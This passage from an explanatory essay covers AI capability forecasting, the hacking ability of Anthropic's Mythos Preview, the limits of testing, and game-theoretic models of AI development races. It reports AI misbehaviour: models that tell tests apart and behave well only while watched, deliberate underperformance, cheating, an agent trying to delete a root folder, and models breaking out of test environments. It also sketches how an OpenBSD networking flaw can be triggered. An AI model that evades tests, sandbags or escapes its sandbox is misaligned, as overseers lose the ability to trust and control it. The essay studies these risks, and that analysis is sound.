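The model also found mistakes that nobody had known about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD's network code keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data it has sent but the other computer hasn't yet confirmed. When a confirmation comes in, the code checks that the end of the confirmed stretch is plausible, but doesn't check the start. This is harmless by itself, but Mythos Preview found that the program would crash if one confirmation both removed the only gap on the list and added a new one. For that to happen, the start of the stretch has to register as both before the gap and beyond everything confirmed so far. An attacker can make this happen because the computer stores positions as numbers that eventually wrap round to zero, like an old car's mileage counter. If the attacker puts the start about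 two billion places away, both comparisons come out true and the machine crashes.

That discovery took patient reasoning about what a program does with unusual numbers, not a special talent for crime, and customers want the same reasoning from a coding assistant. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders can't check this, and even without explicit training, the coding tasks may have included many security problems. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many kinds of test, which is what general improvement would produce.

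In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into components of an attack and then join them into a complete one. That was a main reason Anthropic restricted the release.

### How big the leap was

A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so an outside review is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

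Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, which both scored close to the maximum.

Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model builds exploits. The evidence about *finding* vulnerabilities is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could the amount spent on running it. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending. Mythos Preview found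 one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview. It found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would be effective against a well-defended system.

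### Kind, level and date

A designer who asks "could we have seen this coming?" might mean whether we could have predicted that models would learn to hack at all, how well this one would do it, or that it would happen by April 2026.

Everyone in the field could have predicted that models would develop some hacking ability. AISI had been testing models for it since 2023, and in 2021 Carlsmith had listed hacking among the skills that bring power. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, points out that models already showed sophisticated hacking skill throughout 2025.

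The level of ability was much harder to foresee. Opus 4.6 had failed at nearly every exploit, so there was little reason to expect 181 successes from its successor.

A seven-month error in the date is large when a field's abilities double several times a year. Seven months can also be enough time to repair the world's browsers. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi disputes that the model broke the trend. He argues that its progress looks normal given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. That makes the date more predictable in hindsight, but only for someone who knew how large a model Anthropic was building.

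Foreseeing the kind of ability is already enough reason to build tests and safeguards for it. A developer needs the level to know whether the safeguards are strong enough, and the date to know whether they will be ready. (Courts have their own test of what a developer should have foreseen.)

### Why loss is smooth and skills are not

Forecasters can usually predict a model's *loss*, which measures how well the model predicts a test text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 1.39 if the probability is 25%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and zero if the model is certain. The loss is the average of these values over every fragment of the test text, and lower is better.

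Loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, training text and computing power. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes this relation as a power law. For example, if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, then a tenfold increase in C always cuts the loss by 11%, whether the model is small or enormous. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a power law to their losses and estimate the loss of a big model before paying to train it.

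People who buy or fear a model care about whether it can finish a task, not about its loss, and success at a long task can rise sharply even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model has to get all of them right, and its average loss on each step halves with every generation. The chance of getting one step right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all 50 right is e^(−50 × loss).

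| Generation | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 98.8% | 54% |

A tester who gives each generation a hundred attempts will probably see no successes from the first, none or one from the second, and about 8, 29 and 54 from the next three. From the first two results, the tester would conclude that the model can't do the task. Two generations later it often can, though nothing inside it has changed suddenly.

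Real tasks are less tidy, since a model can notice a mistake and go back. Testers can also get some warning by scoring partial success. Carlini and colleagues did this when they had models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from one to five, where five meant taking full control. Opus 4.6 caused well over a hundred crashes at the lowest grades and one at grade three. Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten fully patched programs. The results for Opus 4.6 showed that it could crash programs, but gave little sign that its successor would take control of them.

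Loss can also be a poor warning sign because it is an average over all the test text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of that text. If the skill matters for one fragment in 10,000, and the model's loss on those fragments drops from 3 to 0.5, the overall loss drops by 0.00025, which is too little for a forecaster to notice.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that one reason for caution is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement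 learning.

### A trend that broke

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Someone extending the old trend at the end of 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.022 over the next year, but at the new rate a fall of that size took about seven weeks.

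People disagree about why. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, people inside the company could have seen the break coming, and the steep part of the line may not last. The measurement could also be faulty. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports this worry but doubts it, noting that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between the earliest models and GPT-4o.

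He also observes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while the models became far more useful through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This makes it harder to forecast abilities from loss. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

When loss later began to improve faster, two indices of capability did not show the same break. METR's hypothesis is that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use a longer output, such as written-out reasoning, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

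Capability indices have also broken from their trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster who relied on a steady trend would therefore have underestimated progress at least twice in three years, on different measures and for different reasons.

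### Working out a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon grows. The earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The estimate for models from 2024 and 2025 was a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

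Start from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, rounded to five hours in December 2025, and ask when an agent will manage a task that takes a person a working month, about 160 hours. The time needed is

D × log₂(160 ÷ 5)

where D is the doubling time. Since 160 is 32 times five, and 32 is two multiplied by itself five times, this comes to five doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Predicted date |
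|---|---|---|
| 2.8 months | 14 months | February 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 17.5 months | May 2027 |
| 4.2 months | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | 35 months | November 2028 |

Figures of 2.8 and 4.2 months each differ from 3.5 by only 20%, a modest error for a rate based on a small number of models. But they put the predicted date seven months apart, about as long as the lead that surprised people in Mythos Preview. A planner using the old seven-month figure would expect to have a year and a half longer to prepare than one using the newer estimate.

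An error in the doubling time also shifts the predicted date more when the target is further away. For a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours, the same 20% error moves the date by six months in either direction. An error in the starting point shifts the date by the same amount however far away the target is. If the horizon in December 2025 was really ten hours, or two and a half, the date moves by one doubling time.

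None of this allows for another break in the trend. The post itself forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. Developers could multiply that share many times while it was tiny without spending much more in total, but they can't do so forever. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure", which makes it harder even to check a forecast once its date has come.

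### What testing adds

Testing a finished model avoids most of this guesswork about how capable it will be. Anthropic did not need to predict how many Firefox exploits Mythos Preview would build, because it could count them before anyone outside the company had the model. Testing can also produce evidence beyond a score. When METR examined GPT-5 before its release, it had AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results were misleading.

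A good result proves that a model can do something, but a bad one is harder to interpret because the testers may have prompted the model poorly. For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues set up each copy of the model on an isolated computer, where it could run the program and test suspected flaws. They had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain vulnerabilities, assigned different copies to different files, and asked a final copy whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. Someone who pasted in the code and asked once whether anything was wrong would probably have found far less, and might have reported that the model was mediocre.

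Whether testers find an ability also depends on how much they spend. The OpenBSD discovery took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total, although the successful run cost less than $50. If each run has one chance in a thousand of finding such a flaw, a tester who pays for ten runs has about a 1% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 63% with a thousand runs and 95% with three thousand. An attacker with a large budget may therefore find abilities that a tester with a small one honestly reported as absent.

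The confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview illustrates a simpler problem. Developers keep training a model while others test it, so even a careful test of an early version can understate the abilities of the version customers eventually get.

Tests can also overstate what a system can do. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its short research updates, reported in March 2026 that about half of the code that recent agents wrote and that passed a popular programming test was not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. AISI's test networks were vulnerable, whereas most valuable targets have somebody defending them.

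The hardest problem is a model that can detect when it is being tested. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This mainly threatens measurements of propensity, since a model that detects a trap can behave well until the test ends. It could also distort measurements of capability if a model had some reason to fail on purpose. METR's check for deliberate failure in GPT-5 was reassuring, but it dates from 2025 and depended on the model's reasoning being honest enough to use as evidence.

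### What developers look for

Testers also have to decide what to test for, and most companies that build agents don't have a team like Anthropic's hunting for unwanted skills. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who were building agents for jobs such as customer support and IT. Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about their product and rated how relevant various risks were to it. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five randomly chosen risks from those they had rated relevant and explained the order. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the team's safeguards against each.

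The developers mostly looked for ways the product might fail at its job. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose mistakes pile up over a long task. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of company secrets or personal information. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules they had written for it, and one of them said that the constraints "are not really constraints". Another developer's company security team had noticed his or her agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

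They paid much less attention to job losses and users' privacy. One of them put off dealing with the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Lee and colleagues counted ten risks in these discussions. None came from a skill that the underlying model had picked up but the product didn't need, which is the sort of risk Mythos Preview presented.

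Ignorance only partly explains this. Developers prioritised risks that threatened the agent's performance, its popularity with users or the company's legal compliance. Safeguards cost money and take time, and 22 of the 35 mentioned the extra engineering. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse, because they usually meant giving it fewer tools, less data or less freedom. Fifteen described risks they considered someone else's responsibility. One developer, who called himself "the tech guy", said that regulation was "not really my concern". Ten had trouble assessing the risks at all, often because they had no reliable examples of correct behaviour to test against.

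The interviews covered only IBM, whose developers build products on top of models, so we can't learn from their answers what researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic look for when they train a model. Some of the people who analysed the interviews also worked for IBM. But Lee and colleagues deliberately recruited developers who had already dealt with the risks of agents, and who they say are probably more alert to risk than most, so a typical team may well overlook more.

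## Competition, investment and the argument that others will build it anyway

Safeguards can make an agent slightly worse, as some of the IBM developers found. A company can still sell such an agent for years if nobody else has a better one. But if a rival is a few weeks behind, the company may lose its market because of the safeguards, and its staff may start to argue that the rival will build the dangerous version anyway, probably with less care. Many developers who fear AI give this as a reason for building it. Whether it is a good reason depends largely on how the rival responds.

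### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

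A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team dislikes seeing the rival win. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s, and the follower has to decide whether to overtake. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

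s − D > s × (1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides gives −D > −s × e, which is the same as s > D/e.

If the leader is more careful than D/e, the follower will overtake it. Being less careful than that would raise the leader's own chance of disaster without helping it win. It therefore settles at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1, because 1 means taking every precaution.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
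|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When enmity is highest, the leader runs a 70% risk of ruining everyone, itself included, to stay ahead of a team that never overtakes it, even though neither team is stupid or misinformed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this level of risk gradually, with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the other.

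### More teams and more information

With more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each one's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
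| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows every other team's capability, extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

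More surprisingly, information raises the risk. In this example, two teams that know nothing take every precaution, while two that know everything run a 42% risk. This is because a team has to know that the race is close before it will drop precautions to win.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a small lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. They found that if small leads are nearly decisive, teams that know each other's capabilities are in more danger than teams that know only their own. Otherwise, knowing each other's capabilities is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing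 for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Rules, customers and repeated play

Armstrong and colleagues left out regulation, but their algebra shows why it could help. Suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.4 from everyone, with D at 0.3 and e at 1. The follower can't go below 0.4, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 30%, below the 60% that the law would allow. But if the law binds only the leader, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Developers who say that stopping alone would make things worse are making a similar argument.

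They also assumed that safety only slows a team down, but it can also attract customers. If half of what a team loses to precautions comes back through extra sales that pay for research, the follower must give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. With D at 0.3 and e at 1, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6. But customers mostly pay for safety that benefits them directly. A bank wants an assistant that won't leak account details, and has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a global disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

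The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing can't last, because a firm does better by holding back. In between, either racing or holding back can persist, and a firm may see no point in speeding up if it expects its rival to do the same in response.

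Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide what it has built until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. So a firm may be tempted to hurry when it knows a rival is close, but also when it can't see whether the rival is keeping to a slower pace.

Even firms that trust each other may choose a pace that is bad for everyone else. In the simplest version of this model, if profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both keep pace with safety, both prefer to race unless racing carries more than about a 5% chance of disaster each year. This is because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if firms also care about the harm to society.

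Some firms might race even if they expected to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed, and beyond a certain number the firms keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This explains how an executive can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions on it, and why the same executive might welcome a law that slowed everyone down.

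*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that a shared catastrophe, however large, doesn't affect any racer's decision. That holds only if a racer's caution has no effect on the chance of catastrophe, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the winner can greatly reduce that chance by being careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suits all three developers, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the racing figures from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition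 until the developers raced at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real developers race. It is more useful for showing that if one developer slows to the common pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under the rule.

All of these are calculations of how people would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had pairs of people play a game in which they raced each other. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

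Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take more care when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Patterns found this way need a new experiment to confirm them. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. Still, this is one of the few pieces of direct evidence, and it suggests that people in a race respond more to what their rival does than to the level of risk.

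### The money in late 2026

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. She writes that the leading developers have to outpace their competitors to make a profit on that spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. At the time, investors expected it to seek a valuation of $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, down from a projection of $2 trillion in August, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic began marketing 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, for a total of roughly $58 to $64 billion.

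Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. But it had promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing very quickly. Mowshowitz puts its growth in that quarter at 45% and calls this "not good", partly because its models had for a time been weaker than its rivals'.

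Anthropic could have survived a slow year. It had $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But in a slow year it would have had much more trouble justifying its share price and paying for the computing power it had ordered.

Customers can also switch to a competitor's model. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them, often more cheaply than a company can buy access to a closed model. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and American developers' models accounted for 33%. OpenRouter's users can switch models very easily, so the figures exaggerate how quickly a bank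 or a hospital would leave its supplier, but they do show that many programmers will take a cheaper model when it is good enough.

In the race model, low-cost followers make D smaller and the fear of losing a trillion-dollar business makes e larger, and both changes lower the leader's safety. But a valuable company also has more to lose in a disaster, which gives it a reason to be more careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that give more weight to distant profits are more likely to hold back. This is reassuring only if the people in charge expect to still be there when those profits arrive and think a disaster is likely enough to threaten those profits.

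### The developers' reasons

Developers rarely cite their share price as a reason to build dangerous systems. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders write that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if people manage it well. These benefits are a serious reason to build. If AI could cure a disease that kills a million people a year, delaying the cure by a year would mean a million more deaths.

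Another reason developers build powerful AI is that somebody worse might otherwise build it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead over authoritarian states in powerful AI. Vice President Vance, quoted in Lawfare, feared that if America paused for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Lawfare also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than imperfect alignment.

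Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that researchers need powerful models to do useful safety research, because some problems appear only in such models. This is plainly true in some cases, since nobody could have studied how a model disguises its plans to cheat before models could make plans and write them down.

### When joining a race lowers the risk

Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to join a race. If it stays out, there is a chance q that its rivals build the system anyway, and if they do, the chance of catastrophe is r. If it joins, it wins with probability w, and the chance of catastrophe is then c. If it joins and loses, its rivals have had to hurry, which raises their risk by a. Joining lowers the total risk if

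w × c + (1 − w) × (r + a) < q × r

Say the rivals' risk is 20%, the careful developer's is 10%, and it has one chance in three of winning.

| Chance that rivals build it anyway | Extra risk from making them hurry | Total risk if the developer stays out | Total risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 5 percentage points | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 10 percentage points | 20% | 23.3% |
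| 80% | None | 16% | 16.7% |

In the best case, joining lowers the risk by about three percentage points, which is a lot if the catastrophe is human extinction. But even a developer twice as careful as its rivals loses this advantage if its entry makes them a quarter more dangerous, or if there was a one in five chance that they would never have built the system.

If one company held back, others would certainly still build frontier models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample that *Artificial Intelligence* uses, and American ones released 68. But the others would often do so a few months later. Without Anthropic, for example, other developers would probably have taken that much longer to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which would have given the people who repair browsers more time to prepare. The argument that others will build it anyway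 therefore fits a company in the middle of the field better than one at the front, because the middle company's absence would hardly change when a capability arrives. But that company is also less likely to win the race, so its caution matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their algebra also works if the teams differ, and the follower's enmity is what limits the leader's safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a follower with an enmity of 1 takes a 70% risk, however low its own enmity. If the follower's enmity is 0.3 or less, a leader with the same advantage can safely take every precaution. A careful team may therefore do more good as a relaxed follower than by winning. OpenAI's charter includes a promise along these lines, to stop competing with another careful project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. Developers who say they must have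 the lead for safety's sake are planning for the opposite case, in which the careful team is ahead.

A new AI developer may make its rivals hurry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Five years later, the two companies were each other's chief rivals. We can't know how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, but it would have had one fewer strong competitor. A careful newcomer could also slow its rivals down by publishing its safety methods, or by showing that customers will pay for caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convince the others that it will go slower, they should slow down too, though a firm that has promised to buy $800 billion of computing power will find it hard to slow down.

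If others will build the system anyway, the argument from benefits is weaker, because most of the cures will arrive anyway too. A developer can't take credit for all the lives its AI saves while saying that its part in the danger makes no difference. It can take credit for the lives saved by getting the cures sooner, but then it is also responsible for bringing the danger sooner.

Safety researchers need access to capable models, but that doesn't require being first to build them. They can learn a lot from a model that is six months old. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race leaves less time to study the systems at each level of capability. Gan assumes that each month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. Nobody has measured the real figure, but if it is close to that, a developer that builds sooner to study safety has to learn a great deal from the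 new model to make up for the lost months.

The argument about authoritarian rivals is partly about stopping a dictatorship from dominating the world with AI that works perfectly. A person might reasonably accept a higher chance of an AI catastrophe to prevent that, but this doesn't show that racing lowers the total risk. Racing can also be against a state's own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and allows losing control of AI to be much worse than losing to the other state. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each does better by pausing, even if it is purely selfish.

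Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for such a pause currently looks limited. Two evenly matched states will race if they fear each other more than they fear the AI. In some cases the leading state would like to pause, but the one behind sees an opportunity and carries on. This is a problem for anyone who wants the leader to stop alone.

### Kokotajlo, Coxon and the replies

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. He told Mills that he doesn't believe companies can scale up AI safely. He said they should stop using their enormous computing power to build better models, and that the people who do that work "are doing something wrong".

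Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Sceptics often suspect that such warnings are advertising. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. (He still had shares in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up every financial interest in AI.)

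He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it might in the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. His worry is weak evidence of what Anthropic has done, but it fits the race model well, because the leader in that model cuts corners under pressure from a close rival. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among people who were arguing for pushing ahead. If he is right, part of the enmity comes from inside the company, which could act to reduce it.

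The reply from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, strengthens the critics' case. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The case for joining the race rests on c being lower than r. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, the careful developer's system may be about as dangerous as anyone else's, and then joining can't lower the risk. Anthropic has the more careful reputation, but within about a week of OpenAI's admission in the summer of 2026, it announced that its models, too, had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

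AI Impacts compares the race to several cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy city will get its horse inside first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by having the biggest horse. When a developer builds a system on the grounds that its rivals will build it anyway, it gives those rivals the same excuse.

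Some of the replies are weak. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect of the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out, through willpower, how to scale up these models safely. Perhaps they can, but willpower doesn't give them a method. President Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Others point out that courts could hold companies liable for unsafe products, but that works only if the courts still function after an accident and the company can pay.

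A better reply is that an AI company can fail to solve the control problem and still be safer than its rivals, because it may notice the danger sooner and be more willing to hold something back, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. If its most worried staff resigned, the company would carry on with less worried people, and if the whole company stopped, its customers would move to OpenAI, Google or a cheap Chinese model. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic won't do so alone. Gan's result that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule partly supports that position. But one developer's restraint still achieves something, so the result is a poor reason for doing nothing until everybody else agrees.

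Employees make a similar argument about their own jobs, which somebody else would take if they quit. Kokotajlo told Mills that OpenAI staff had invited him back to talk about his safety research, and that people at the companies kept asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Coxon's departure probably didn't slow Anthropic. But the day after his posts appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Unlike a resignation, such a law would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, though not developers in China.

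## How added capability changes the chance of catastrophe

Senator Sanders's bill to pause AI development would make people safer only if more capable systems are more dangerous, which isn't obvious. A coding assistant that understands databases is less likely to wipe one by mistake. But people also give a better assistant more jobs and more passwords, and they watch it less, so it can do more damage even if it makes fewer mistakes.

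### A simple formula

The expected number of catastrophes in a year is

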